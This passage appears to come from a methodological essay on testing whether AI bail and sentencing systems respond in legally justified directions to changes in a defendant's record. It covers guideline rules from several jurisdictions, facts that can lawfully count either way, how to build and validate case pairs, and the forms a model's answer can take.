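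Whether a more serious prior conviction adds points can also depend on the current offense. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 9.94A.525* (2023), an adult's earlier violent felony generally counts two points if the present offense is also violent. If the present offense is nonviolent, any earlier adult felony generally counts one point, so making the earlier felony violent doesn't add points. Developers can constrain a risk model so that graver convictions count at least as much as lesser ones, a property called pairwise monotonicity, but a tester can't assume that an existing legal rule has this property.

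The same difficulty arises whenever two facts change in opposite directions. Return to the defendant at offense level 20 in category II, with a range of 37 to 46 months, and suppose that the tester makes the offense less serious and the record worse:

| Offense level | Category | Range (months) | Compared with 37–46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | III | 33–41 | Lower |
| 19 | III | 37–46 | Equal |
| 19 | IV | 46–57 | Higher |

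When one fact gets better and another gets worse, neither case is at least as bad as the other in every respect, so the monotonicity rule doesn't constrain the outputs. The federal table settles these three comparisons because it assigns a number to each fact. But a tester who relies on those numbers is checking the system against a known answer, which is a different and more demanding test. There are no such numbers for most bail decisions, or for sentences in systems without such a table.

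### Guidelines in England and Wales and in China

Judges in England and Wales use guidelines that the Sentencing Council publishes for each offense. A judge places the offense in a category according to the harm done and the offender's culpability, begins at that category's starting point, and then moves up or down for aggravating and mitigating facts. Section 65 of the Sentencing Act 2020 requires the court to treat a previous conviction as aggravating if it can reasonably do so, given the conviction's age and relevance to the present offense. A court may therefore give an old or unrelated conviction no weight, but the section gives it no ground for treating one as a reason for leniency. The sentence with an added conviction should be at least as severe as the sentence without it, but not necessarily more severe, because no text assigns points to earlier convictions or sets a minimum increase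 for them.

China's guidelines come closer to arithmetic. Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms*, turn them into a formula, which in simplified form is

sentence = benchmark × adjustments, cut off at the legal minimum and maximum

The benchmark starts from the basic facts of the crime and rises with its consequences, such as the number of people injured. Judges adjust it for facts such as recidivism and voluntary surrender. In 2021, the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate issued guidelines that direct judges to add 10% to 40% of the benchmark for recidivists. Recidivists in Chinese law are, roughly, people who commit another crime serious enough for prison within five years of finishing a prison term. For voluntary surrender, judges *may* take off up to 40%, or more if the crime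 is minor.

A court must increase the sentence for recidivism, but it may choose whether to reduce it for surrender. Suppose the benchmark is 80 months and the legal limits are 36 and 120. Recidivism raises the sentence to between 88 and 112 months, so the order is strict, as it is for any benchmark below the maximum. Surrender could lower the sentence to 48 months or leave it at 80, so the order is weak.

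*Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real fraud case in which a man in Hunan Province cheated a buyer out of 50,000 yuan. Hunan's court rules class that amount as "huge," which under national law means three to ten years in prison. He confessed, repaid the money and obtained the victim's forgiveness, and the court gave him the minimum of three years. Another mitigating fact would not have shortened the sentence unless it was one that allows a court to go below the minimum. Raising the amount stolen past the "huge" threshold would not necessarily lengthen a sentence either, because the bracket below runs up to three years, so a court could give three years on either side of the threshold.

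Some tests of legal AI do not account for these limits. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists recidivism and surrender among the changes that should alter a model's output. Its "change alignment" measure counts how often the output differs, so a model would score well even if it shortened the sentence of every recidivist, and would lose credit for correctly keeping a sentence at its legal maximum.

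### Justifying an expected direction

A tester can avoid most of these mistakes by writing down four things before running any cases.

1. **The legal source.** The tester should name the provision, the jurisdiction and the date of the text, and confirm that it governs the output under test. The *Criminal History Enhancements Sourcebook* finds great diversity in how American jurisdictions treat earlier crimes, and the rules also change over time. The U.S. Sentencing Commission has already published a further guideline amendment that takes effect on March 15, 2027. Even a single tool can have two sets of rules in use: APPR's *PSA Scoring Manual 2022 Edition* (2022) lets places that had already validated the PSA locally keep the scoring rules from 2020.

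2. **The order.** This should be a single sentence that covers the change, the output and whether ties pass. For the federal table it could be: "Adding one earlier sentence must not lower either end of the guideline range." A strict order needs a rule that guarantees some increase, and the tester should point to it.

3. **The conditions.** For a weak order on the federal range, the offense level must not fall, and the rest of the record must stay the same. A strict order needs a much longer list. The added sentence must be recent enough to count, must be separate from the others and must not exceed a cap. It must also carry the defendant into a new category, in a row where the two ranges differ.

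4. **A lawyer's attempt to break it.** The lawyer looks for a decision that a court could defend in which the worse case gets the more lenient output. For an added felony, they might ask whether it was part of the same conduct as the present offense, in which case federal rules don't treat it as a prior sentence at all. For a misdemeanor that becomes a felony, they would find the falling PSA score. A successful attack means that the tester must narrow the conditions or, if the fact can lawfully count either way, drop it.

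## Facts that can lawfully push the outcome either way

A lawyer could argue some facts either way, however carefully the tester words the conditions. Mental illness is a common example. One judge may shorten a sentence because the illness made the defendant less to blame, while another may lengthen it because the illness makes the defendant more likely to hurt someone again. An appeal court could let both sentences stand. If the tester had listed mental illness as a mitigating fact, the longer sentence would count as a violation even though the judge made no mistake.

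Some of these false alarms go away once the tester states one more fact in both versions of the case. Others occur because the law lets the judge choose, and then the tester has to leave out the fact that can push the outcome either way.

### Less blame but more danger

The best-known statement of the problem comes from a death penalty case, *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989). Penry had confessed that he killed a woman to avoid being caught. His lawyers presented evidence that he had an intellectual disability and had been abused as a child. Texas law required a death sentence if the jury answered yes to three questions: whether he had acted deliberately, whether he would probably be dangerous in the future, and whether he had responded unreasonably to any provocation by the victim.

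The evidence suggested that Penry's disability kept him from learning from his mistakes, which made jurors more likely to answer yes to the second question. The U.S. Supreme Court called his disability and history of abuse a "two-edged sword" because they could reduce his blame for the crime but also indicate that he would be dangerous. Jurors who thought him less blameworthy could not express that view through any of the questions, so the Court sent the case back for resentencing. In *Brewer v. Quarterman* (2007), the Court applied the same reasoning to another Texas prisoner.

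Suppose that a sentence S depends on blame B and danger D, and that more of either never shortens it. For a small change in the facts,

ΔS = a·ΔB + b·ΔD, with a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0

On the usual view, an extra felony raises blame, danger or both and lowers neither, so it can't reduce the sentence however a judge weighs them. Penry's disability lowers his blame but raises his danger, so its effect depends on the weight given to each. Under the questions Texas put to jurors, his reduced blame counted for almost nothing. The Court required Texas to let jurors act on it but did not say how much it should count, so the disability could still raise or lower the sentence. In 2002 the Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, but the same disability can still count either way when a judge sets a prison term.

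Addiction can also push the outcome either way, since it weakens self-control and makes another offense more likely. Youth is more complicated because its effect on danger depends on the period being considered. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Graham v. Collins* recounts a lower court's view that jurors could give proper weight to youth when they answered the Texas question about future danger, presumably because people grow out of youthful recklessness. Over a few years, though, young people are generally more likely to get into trouble again. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) fitted a first model to records of 1,003 drug defendants in Washington, D.C., and age appeared to be the most important fact for predicting a new arrest within four years. A two-year risk score could therefore properly rise because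 a defendant is 19, while a judge choosing between 10 and 30 years in prison could properly choose a shorter sentence for the same reason.

Blame should hardly matter in a bail decision, because no court has yet found the defendant guilty. A disability that might shorten a sentence can affect bail only if it suggests a higher or lower risk that the defendant will endanger someone or miss court.

Written rules cover mitigating facts less fully than aggravating ones. According to *Towards a Theory of Mitigation* (2016), the 2014 federal guidelines had hundreds of subsections that raised the offense level and only twenty-five that lowered it. A tester who wants a legal source for the direction in which each fact should move the outcome will therefore test mostly aggravating facts.

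### More guilt and more to trade

A deeper role in a crime is normally aggravating, but it can also help a defendant get a lighter sentence, because the people most deeply involved often have the most information to offer prosecutors. Many federal drug crimes carry a statutory minimum sentence. The law, as quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice, allows a court to go below that minimum to reflect a defendant's "substantial assistance" in the investigation or prosecution of someone else, but only if the government asks it to.

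In *Statement of Stephen J. Schulhofer* (2010), the law professor listed the "cooperation paradox" among the main faults of mandatory minimums. Drug minimums depend on the weight of the drugs, and conspiracy law can hold a minor player responsible for the same weight as the head of the network. Suppose the head and a courier both face ten years. The head names three suppliers and gets six years, while the courier, who knows only the man who handed over the bag, serves all ten.

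The Federal Public Defender for D.C. described a real defendant who had too little information to trade for a lower sentence. He was in jail awaiting trial on cocaine charges from 1994, and his plea agreement had no cooperation clause because he had no detailed information about his supplier. Tease (1992), in *Downward Departures for Substantial Assistance*, quotes a federal appeals court's warning that the guidelines could also produce the "anomalous result" of a lower sentence for someone with a serious record than for a first offender.

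It is unclear how often the more culpable person gets the lighter sentence. Prosecutors usually want information about people higher up, which a courier may have and the head of a network may not. Congress has also exempted some less culpable defendants from the mandatory minimums through a provision known as the safety valve. The Congressional Research Service (2015) explains that Congress created it out of concern that more and less culpable offenders could receive equally severe penalties. The First Step Act later opened it to people with slightly longer criminal records.

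A tester can remove most of this problem by stating in both versions that the defendant gave the authorities no help. If the system still gives the organizer a shorter sentence than the courier, the fact that organizers often have information to trade can't justify the result, because the reduction is for help the defendant has given.

### A different charge or a different court

A changed fact can also bring the case under a different rule. In Schulhofer's example, a first offender with a minimal role in the sale of 495 grams of cocaine would face 27 to 33 months. With five more grams, a five-year minimum applies and the sentence roughly doubles. The sentence moves in the expected direction here, but a change of rule can also make it lighter when the facts get worse.

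Weldon Angelos, a first-time offender, received 55 years because he had carried a gun, without displaying it, during four small marijuana deals. Another offender sentenced the same day for second-degree murder got 22 years. A tester who replaced the marijuana deals with the murder would see the sentence drop by 33 years. The statute required Angelos's sentence, and the judge imposed it reluctantly. A system that reproduced both sentences would make no legal error, though most people would call the difference absurd.

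Treatment courts can have a similar effect. American drug courts offer supervised treatment in place of jail, generally to people with a serious addiction and a high risk of reoffending, and some accept only defendants charged with a felony. A woman with a mild drug habit and a misdemeanor charge might spend 30 days in jail, while a woman with a severe addiction and a felony charge might go home under supervision. The second outcome may not be more lenient, since the program can last a year or more and failing it can mean prison. But if the AI's output is days in custody, the woman with the more serious case gets the lower number.

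The remedy is to state the charge and the court in both versions and choose an edit that changes neither. For a defendant near an eligibility threshold, such an edit may not exist. An extra year of age can move a 17-year-old from juvenile to adult court, and an extra conviction can make a defendant ineligible for a treatment program or the safety valve.

### Drunk in London, drunk in Texas

Intoxication can raise or lower a sentence, depending on the jurisdiction. Sentencing guidelines in England and Wales list being under the influence of alcohol or drugs as an aggravating factor. The Texas Penal Code doesn't allow voluntary intoxication as a defense, but it lets a defendant offer evidence of temporary insanity caused by intoxication to reduce the punishment. Ordinary drunkenness doesn't count as temporary insanity in Texas, so the two rules conflict only in extreme cases.

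Drunkenness can lawfully lengthen a sentence in some jurisdictions and shorten it in others, so if a prompt says the defendant was drunk but does not name the jurisdiction, there is no correct direction for the sentence to move. If a language model gives a longer sentence in one such case and a shorter one in the next, it may have learned both rules but lack the information to determine which applies. Naming the jurisdiction in the prompt solves this.

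### How much an earlier conviction should count

Both of the early experiments relied on criminal records, and the legal rules in the previous section give added convictions a weak order. Legal philosophers disagree far more about whether earlier convictions should count at all. Brand, in *Character and Repeat-Offender Sentencing*, sorts their positions by how the sentence changes as convictions accumulate. The sentence lengths below are invented, in months, for a crime that would deserve 24 months if criminal records were ignored. The last row shows a more radical position that reverses the usual order.

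| Position | No earlier convictions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record has no effect | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Discount for first offenders only | 16 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Progressive loss of mitigation | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Premium with a cap | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 | 48 |
| Premium without limit | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 | 84 |
| Discount for repeat offenders | 24 | 22 | 20 | 18 | 18 |

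Most of the dispute is among retributivists, who hold that punishment should match what the offender deserves. Brand lists R. A. Duff, Mirko Bagaric and Michael Tonry among the writers who have concluded that no use of an offender's criminal record fits a defensible retributivism. A common complaint is that a longer sentence for a repeat offender punishes the old crime twice. George Fletcher argued that the real reason for counting earlier convictions is to protect the public from dangerous people, and that talk of what offenders deserve only hides this.

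von Hirsch (1981), in *Desert and Previous Convictions in Sentencing*, defends the middle position. In everyday life, a person who does something wrong for the first time can say that it was out of character. The excuse doesn't make the act any less wrong, but punishment also expresses disapproval of the person, and von Hirsch thinks that an otherwise good record should soften that disapproval. The excuse gets weaker with each repetition until it is worthless. From then on the offender gets the full sentence for each new crime and never more than that. This is *progressive loss of mitigation*, and it answers the complaint about double punishment, because the repeat offender has only lost a discount.

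Richard Singer objected that punishing first offenders less is the same as punishing repeat offenders more. Von Hirsch replied that this depends on the baseline, and he used an imaginary system that ignores records. Compared with that system, his proposal would punish first offenders less and repeat offenders no more. The reply works in principle, but nobody knows what sentences the imaginary system would impose, so a legislature could describe almost any increase as the loss of a discount.

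His answer to Fletcher is more useful to a tester because it shows that desert and prediction lead to different rules. Under a desert theory, the score for a criminal record should stop rising after a few convictions. The guidelines Pennsylvania was then proposing worked this way, with the fourth felony conviction bringing the maximum of three points for the number of felonies. A theory based on keeping dangerous people off the streets could let the score rise indefinitely. Desert theory also discounts old convictions for fairness, while a predictive theory should count them for as long as they help to predict.

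Other writers believe that repeat offenders deserve a real increase. Lee (2009), in *Recidivism as Omission*, argues that a conviction changes the offender's relationship to the state, and that this can justify a premium without assuming that repeat offenders are bad or defiant. Lee adds that the state has obligations to the offender too, so it may share the blame when someone reoffends. Richard Frase and Julian Roberts would give first offenders a discount and allow a premium with a low cap for repeat offenders. Brand reports that their work limits the premium to half of the total sentence, which is the basis for the 48 months in the table.

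Brand finds that even retributivists who favor a premium for prior convictions overwhelmingly reject its extreme forms, such as laws that count every felony equally toward a severe third-strike sentence. Legislatures have been more willing to adopt harsh premiums. In 1981 California added a fixed term for each earlier prison sentence, although it capped the total for nonviolent crimes, and several states allowed life imprisonment for a third felony of any kind. According to *Punishing Persistence*, the public would find it unjust for someone with six convictions to receive a first offender's sentence, but courts that could give the record unlimited weight would end up punishing past behavior more than the current crime.

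All these positions satisfy the weak order, so a tester can use the rule without deciding which one is right about desert. Only the unlimited premium supports a strict order at every number of convictions.

Some writers seriously defend the last row of the table. In *Less for Recidivists?*, Petersen argues that retributivists have a reason to punish some repeat offenders less than some first offenders. People can lose jobs, public housing, student loans and a driver's license because of a conviction. Petersen argues that if punishment leaves them with too few decent ways to live within the law, they are less to blame for breaking it. The most serious objection he considers is that offenders brought this on themselves by committing the first crime. He replies that few first offenders could have foreseen all the consequences, and some were already short of opportunities. He claims only that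 there is *a* reason for leniency, which other reasons may outweigh.

Lewis (2021), in *The Paradox of Recidivism*, goes further and says that American judges and sentencing commissions should replace the premium with a discount because of how the law now treats people with convictions. Lewis reports that earlier convictions increase sentences sixfold on average in states with sentencing guidelines. Bowers (2021), in *What If Nothing Works?*, considers people whom courts repeatedly punish for jumping subway turnstiles. Their sentences rise to weeks and then months in jail, although by then the convictions may be better evidence of need than of a reason to punish.

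These arguments show that Fluri and colleagues went too far in calling leniency toward a longer record illogical. They weaken the check itself less, because the tester is checking the system against existing sentencing rules, which mostly punish a longer record more harshly. The arguments also depend on the lost job or the lack of housing rather than on the conviction itself. If both versions of a case say that the defendant has a steady job and a home, Petersen's reason for leniency no longer applies. If a description omits those facts, a system could infer that the person with more convictions has fewer opportunities, so the tester should include them.

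### Several offenses at once

Offenses that come before the court together raise a different question from earlier convictions, as von Hirsch points out, because the defendant has not yet been punished for them. Courts in many countries apply a *totality* principle, which requires the combined sentence to be proportionate to the offending as a whole. Suppose a burglary would bring 24 months on its own. Adding the sentences for three similar burglaries would give 72 months. A judge who finds that excessive might impose 16 months for each, to be served consecutively, for a total of 48.

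The second and third burglaries added 24 months instead of 48, but they still made the sentence longer. To impose a shorter sentence because of them, the court would have to decide that three burglaries deserve less than one, and the principle gives no reason for that. If the added offense is trivial next to the main one, the court may add nothing, so an extra offense should either lengthen the sentence or leave it unchanged.

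A careless tester could still find a violation here, because the sentence for the first burglary fell from 24 months to 16 when the others were added. The tester should compare the total sentences instead. Plea bargaining could also distort the results, since a defendant who faces more charges may plead guilty to all of them in return for a lower sentence. The plea should therefore be the same in both versions.

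### Danger and missing court

A bail decision combines two predictions, and the same fact can affect them differently. Let D be the danger to others and F the risk that the defendant will miss court. In a simple model, the judge refuses bail if either one is above its limit:

refuse if D > d or F > f

A longer criminal record can lawfully turn a refusal of bail into a release. For example, a man with no record has just moved to the city and has no family or job there. The judge has little reason to think he is dangerous but refuses bail because he might disappear. If the same man had three old shoplifting convictions and a note on file that he came to all 14 hearings in those cases, he would look slightly more dangerous, but the judge would have good evidence that he comes to court. The judge should then release him if his flight risk (F) is now below its limit and his danger (D) is still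 below its own.

However, the 14 hearings caused the reversal, and the convictions only accompanied them. A fair test separates the two by giving both versions of the defendant the same attendance history. Even then, an added felony implies a few more hearings, which he presumably attended if the file mentions no absences. If he already has a long history of attendance, those hearings add little evidence that he will return to court. The felony may also mean a longer sentence if the court convicts him again, which gives him more reason to flee. The reversal is therefore plausible when attendance is the main new information, but far-fetched when the only stated change is another felony.

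The Public Safety Assessment gives no credit for attending hearings, so a defendant with three convictions and perfect attendance can't get a better score for risk of missing court than an otherwise identical defendant with no convictions.

A reversal in the bail test by Fluri and colleagues could in theory have come from a judgment about the risk of missing court, but the model had no facts about attendance on which to base that judgment. The test would have been easier to interpret if the researchers had asked about danger and missing court separately. A reversal is lawful only if the predicted risk of missing court falls enough to explain it. If both predicted risks rise and the system still switches from refusing release to granting it, attendance can't justify the change.

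### When one more offense lowers the true risk

Danger doesn't necessarily rise with each added offense. A risk score describes people with similar records, and people with four offenses may differ from people with three in ways the record doesn't show.

Suppose that, within two years, police rearrest 50 of every 100 forty-year-olds who have two theft convictions, but only 30 of every 100 who also have a manslaughter conviction. (Both figures are invented.) Most people in the second group have spent years in prison, so their thefts are older, and older thefts are weaker evidence of what they will do next. The manslaughter itself does not make them safer. But if a model is given only the number and type of convictions, 30% is the correct prediction for the second group, and an accurate model will break the monotonicity rule.

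Von Hirsch notes that people tend to repeat minor crimes but seldom repeat serious ones, so a record of petty offenses may predict reoffending better than a record of grave ones. Replacing a theft with a murder in someone's record could then lower the true risk. Measured reoffending can also fall, because someone who spends part of the two-year follow-up in prison for another crime has less time to be rearrested.

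These reversals depend on information missing from the description. If the description gives the date of every conviction and the time spent in prison, and the tester holds these details fixed, it is much harder to explain why an extra offense should lower the risk. A tester who has only the number of offenses should check the data before calling a reversed risk score an error, because such patterns can be real.

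A prediction's accuracy also doesn't determine how a court may use it. Von Hirsch says no desert theory could allow harsher treatment of people with less reprehensible records, even if they are more likely to reoffend. A risk model could correctly rate a petty thief as more likely to reoffend than a murderer, but on von Hirsch's view, a judge who gave the thief a longer sentence for that reason would still be acting unjustly.

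### Could the system know better than its testers?

Lawyers and philosophers had already identified the exceptions above. A system more capable than its testers might find good reasons for a reversal that nobody else had thought of, and the testers would then record its insights as errors. The chess tests avoid this problem because the symmetries of the board hold however well anyone plays, but legal rules about which way a fact should move the outcome are less reliable.

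Whether a more capable system can justify departing from the expected direction depends on where that direction comes from. If a statute requires recidivism to increase the sentence, a judge has no authority to treat recidivism as a reason to reduce it, however intelligent the judge is. If the direction rests on a belief about behavior, such as that people with more felonies miss court more often, a capable system could know that the belief is false for a certain kind of defendant. It should then be able to say so and give a reason that the law allows a court to use.

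Appeals courts already expect human judges to justify their sentences. Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Cunningham* (2005) reports that a federal appeals court reversed a 57-month sentence, although it was within the guideline range, because the record left serious doubt about whether the judge had connected the facts to the sentence. In 2009 the same court threw out another sentence because the judge had not started from the guidelines, according to Marquette University Law School's *Seventh Circuit Demands “Intellectual Discipline” at Sentencing* (2009). Courthouse News quotes the court's rule that a judge who moves farther from the guidelines must offer a more compelling reason. In that case, the range was 37 to 46 months and the judge had imposed 60.

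A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost any answer after the fact, so the tester needs to check a stated reason with another case pair. If the system says it released the man with the extra felony because he attended every hearing in that case, the tester can change the facts so that he missed them all. The system should then refuse release. If it doesn't, the stated reason did not produce the original answer. The system should also give other defendants the same credit for attendance.

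Fluri and colleagues expect that testers may eventually have to use looser rules and have humans or trustworthy models review the violations. That review will be hardest when the system is right for reasons its reviewers can't follow. In chess, one could test a strange move by playing it and seeing who wins. But a defendant has to be able to answer the case for keeping them in jail, and their lawyer can't answer a reason that nobody in the courtroom understands. Requiring a reason that people can understand will sometimes mean rejecting a correct decision. Courts already accept that drawback with human judges, who may not jail someone on a hunch even if their hunches are usually right.

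## Writing the case pairs and questioning the model

Once a legal source has settled which way a fact should move the outcome, the tester writes the case pairs. Mistakes are easy to make here. An added conviction can contradict the defendant's age, and a rewritten paragraph can drop a detail that mattered. A reversed answer may then come from a flaw in the case pair rather than in the model. The tester first chooses the starting cases, then writes the edits, discards the faulty ones, decides how the model should answer, and gives it each version separately, along with some controls.

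### Templates and full narratives

The quickest method is to use a template with blanks for age, charge and record, like the one in the 2023 bail experiment. A program can fill in thousands of pairs, and because it changes one blank at a time, nobody has to check that the rest of the text stayed the same. The values can come from real defendants or from a fuzzer, a program that generates unusual inputs. Christakis and colleagues built their tool to accept either. Data from real defendants is better for estimating how often a model fails, but a fuzzer may find failures that no ordinary record would trigger.

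A template leaves out most of what a court reads. The fact patterns that Chen and colleagues wrote for *Which Changes Matter?* average 135 Chinese characters, while the real cases in one of their other datasets average 889. A model that responds correctly to a fact in a short case may still miss it in a long file.

Full narratives are closer to the real task but much harder to edit. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, started with 20,055 Chinese criminal cases in which the facts established the charge. They wanted to pair each case with a twin in which the facts did not, for instance because the defendant had acted in self-defense. This is a bigger change than adding one conviction, but the editing problems are similar. A language model removed any wording that revealed the court's conclusion and listed the facts that the edit must not contradict, such as ages, dates and sums of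 money. When it wrote the twin, it had to replace any sentence that conflicted with the new fact. The new fact also had to cover every act that could support the charge, so a man accused of three assaults needed an excuse for all three.

Only 12,564 pairs remained after this process and its automatic checks, and reviewers trained in criminal law then cut them to 11,478. A tester working on bail needs to be just as careful to leave out details that reveal the real judge's decision, such as "He has been in custody since his arrest."

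A compromise is to keep the full narrative of the offense word for word and have a program fill in the criminal record in a separate paragraph. The model then reads a realistic case, but the edit changes only the record, as it would in a template.

### Impossible and altered cases

Suppose a template has separate blanks for prior arrests and prior felonies, both set to zero. If the tester changes only the felonies to three, the new defendant has three felonies but no arrests. A model could reasonably treat the felonies as a clerical error and ignore them. The check also assumes that a court could defend some answer to each version, which may not be true of an impossible case.

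Age causes similar problems. A man who has just turned 20 can't have served three separate one-year prison terms as an adult. The felony rule by Christakis and colleagues doesn't prevent this, because its cap of 20 is the same at every age. Other edits are possible in themselves but contradict the rest of the file. For example, if the added conviction put the defendant in prison for most of last year, he can't have held the steady job mentioned elsewhere in the file.

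Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, deal with this by writing down rules that link the fields. They describe an edited case as

x′ = x + a + ε

where x is the original record, a is the deliberate change and ε is whatever follows from it. Some rules limit a single field, for example by letting a count only go down. Joint rules limit several fields together. In their data on 29,400 people from New York State, one joint rule is

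prior arrests = 0 ⟹ prior felonies = 0

and similar rules cover misdemeanors, violent offenses and the remaining count of past offenses. A program proposes a random change, a solver checks it against the rules, and the program tries again if the change breaks one.

These rules are loose because they apply only when there are no arrests. They would allow a defendant with one arrest and 60 felonies. A tester could add that violent convictions can't outnumber all convictions, and that time served in adult prison can't exceed the years since the defendant turned 18. Requiring at least as many arrests as convictions would be wrong, because one arrest can lead to several convictions.

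Joint rules can also adjust a second field automatically. In a credit dataset, Cheon and colleagues add a year to a person's age for each extra year at the same address. In a monotonicity check, changing age as well would create a new problem, because age can itself affect a bail decision or sentence. It is better to reject the edit and start with an older defendant.

Inaccurate rules can cause a test to miss real failures as well as report false ones. When Cheon and colleagues used a simplified version of their rules to choose a model that detects bots on Twitter, the chosen model seemed impossible to fool. Under the exact rules, accounts could change 57.1% of its predictions by changing their behavior.

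Whether an edit should include its likely consequences is less obvious. The same researchers tested part of a British score for allocating liver transplants, which sometimes predicts that a patient would survive longer without a transplant if they had cancer. For patients aged 40 to 59, they found violations in more than half of cases, both when they changed only the facts about the cancer and when they added possible effects such as kidney trouble. When they also varied the patient's blood results, the rate fell to about 10%. They recommend repeating a test with every plausible version of the edit. In a criminal case, the first test should change only the conviction, because the legal rule is about the conviction and not about the job the defendant lost because of it. A second test that includes the lost job would show whether adding it changes the result.

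### Ladders, additions and removals

A single pair compares two points, while a ladder tests the same defendant at several steps, such as 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 prior convictions. Each step keeps the convictions from the step below. If a model gave sentences of 24, 30, 36, 30 and 48 months, a tester who compared only the first and last would see a sensible increase and miss the drop at five convictions.

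Ladders also need fewer answers. Five answers allow ten comparisons, which would take 20 answers as separate pairs. But the comparisons are not independent, since one stray answer can produce as many as four violations. For yes/no answers, a ladder is a far stricter test than a pair. Only six of the 32 possible sets of five answers are in order. Four of these switch once from release to refusal, and the other two are all releases or all refusals. A system that chose each answer by coin toss would pass 75% of single pairs but only 19% of five-step ladders.

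The steps in the number of prior convictions should be small at the low end, where most real defendants are and where a first conviction may matter most. Larger steps at the high end test whether the model still behaves sensibly with records it has rarely seen. Fluri and colleagues used similarly uneven steps in their forecasting tests, asking for the same quantity in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040.

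A tester can make a case worse by adding an aggravating fact or removing a mitigating one. Doing both is useful because they usually change the length of the text in opposite directions. If a model errs on both kinds of change, its response to length can't be the whole explanation.

Removing a fact takes more care because the omission is ambiguous. If the tester deletes "he returned the money," the defendant may have kept it, or the file may just not mention that he returned it. The worse version should say that he has returned none of it. In a full narrative, the tester must also remove every other trace of the deleted fact, such as a victim's thanks for the repayment.

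### Random pairs and directed search

Testing randomly selected cases shows how often a model fails on a given population of defendants. A directed search for likely failures can find far more of the serious ones. Fluri and colleagues tried both methods on the chess program Leela. Their directed search used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered the positions that produced the biggest disagreements. It found fewer small disagreements than random sampling but up to nine times as many very large ones.

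The gain can be much smaller. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, had a language model reword or remove either a random word or the word that most influenced a classifier's prediction. Choosing the influential word raised the rate of confirmed failures from 3.91% to 4.63%.

For bail, the tester can direct the search by putting each starting case to the model several times and keeping the ones that get a mixture of yes and no. These cases are close to the model's dividing line, so a small edit is more likely to change the answer.

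Cheon and colleagues sample evenly by default because nobody knows in advance which changes will expose a fault, and a search that skips some kinds of change will miss the faults they would expose. A tester with enough money should run a random sample first and a directed search afterward, and report the two separately, because the failure rate in cases chosen for being likely to fail is a poor estimate of the rate for ordinary defendants.

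### How often generated edits are faulty

A program that fills in blanks makes few mistakes if its rules are right, but edits to free text go wrong much more often. Chen and Besenk asked people to judge 383 edits that were meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. An edit counted as valid if the correct answer stayed the same and the text still read naturally. Of the edits in which a language model reworded or removed an important word, 74.1% were valid, compared with 8.6% of those in which a program inserted words at random places.

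Faulty edits can account for most of the failures that a test appears to find. In one of Chen and Besenk's experiments, a program deleted the most influential word from movie reviews, and 17.57% of the edits changed the model's prediction. After automatic filters removed the edits that altered the meaning or read badly, the figure was 1.71%. In the large study of language models by Cho and colleagues, people checked more than 900 apparent violations and judged 62% to be real. Faulty edits were the most common cause of false alarms. For example, a program meant to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul," which left the question unreadable.

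Rerunning a test doesn't expose faulty edits. Cho and colleagues repeated each failed test until it had run ten times. Of the false alarms caused by faulty edits, 46% failed every time, compared with 21% of the real faults. The model was responding consistently to a changed question, so a violation that always recurs may still be the tester's mistake.

Chen and Besenk's meaning filter accepts an edit only if a second model judges that each version follows from the other. People agreed that 94.7% of the accepted edits left the correct answer unchanged, but the filter also rejected many edits they considered valid. The filter works for controls, where the meaning should stay the same. It would reject an aggravating edit, such as changing "he has two convictions" to "he has three convictions", because the edit is meant to change the meaning.

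Aggravating edits to free text therefore need a human reader with legal training. In the project by Wang and colleagues, two law students independently reviewed each of the 12,564 pairs that had passed the automatic checks. They disagreed on 1,492 (12%), and a law professor decided those. Together they rejected 1,086 pairs (8.6%). If a tester can't have every pair read, someone should at least read every pair that produced a violation and a random sample of the rest, since a faulty edit can also hide a violation.

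### The form of the answer

| Form of answer | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Matches a bail decision | Hides any change that doesn't cross the line |
| Yes, no or undecided | Shows when the model would leave the matter to a judge | The tester must define "undecided" and rank it in advance |
| Risk score, such as 1 to 10 | Shows smaller changes | The right direction depends on how people really behave |
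| Months in prison | Shows small changes on a scale that courts use | Legal limits and round numbers produce ties |
| Probability stated by the model | Works with any language model | Models tend to choose round figures |
| Probability read from the model | Shows the smallest changes | Needs access to the model's internal scores |

An undecided option is useful if the instructions define it, for example as meaning that a judge should hold a full hearing. It then belongs between granting and refusing bail. Without this option, some models will still decline to choose, as GPT-3.5-turbo did in the bail experiment, so the tester has to decide beforehand how to treat those replies.

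Fluri and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 often gave probabilities in multiples of 5%. Such rounding can create small inconsistencies when two answers should add up to 100%, but it can't reverse the order of two answers. If one probability is higher than another, the rounded figures are either in the same order or equal, so under a weak order rounding can hide a violation but never create one. The same is true when a model prefers sentences of 24 or 36 months to 27.

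Reading a probability from the model means looking at the scores, called logits, that it gives to each possible answer just before it writes one. Wang and colleagues subtract the score for "not established" from the score for "established." For bail, the same margin would be

s = z(refuse) − z(release)

and if these are the only two answers, the probability of refusal is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose an added felony lowers s from 2.4 to 1.4. The probability of refusal falls from 92% to 80%, which is the wrong direction, but a yes/no test would record two refusals and find nothing.

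Some models give probabilities directly. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) describes a model trained on court records that assigns a probability to each possible outcome, so the researchers could change a defendant's number of prior cases and record how the probabilities changed.

The internal scores are less useful for a language model that reasons at length before it answers. Its reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time it reaches the final word, so the probability will be close to 0 or 1. The tester can instead ask about the same case 20 times and use the share of refusals. This takes more computation, but it works without access to the scores and tests the model the way a court would use it.

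### One version per conversation

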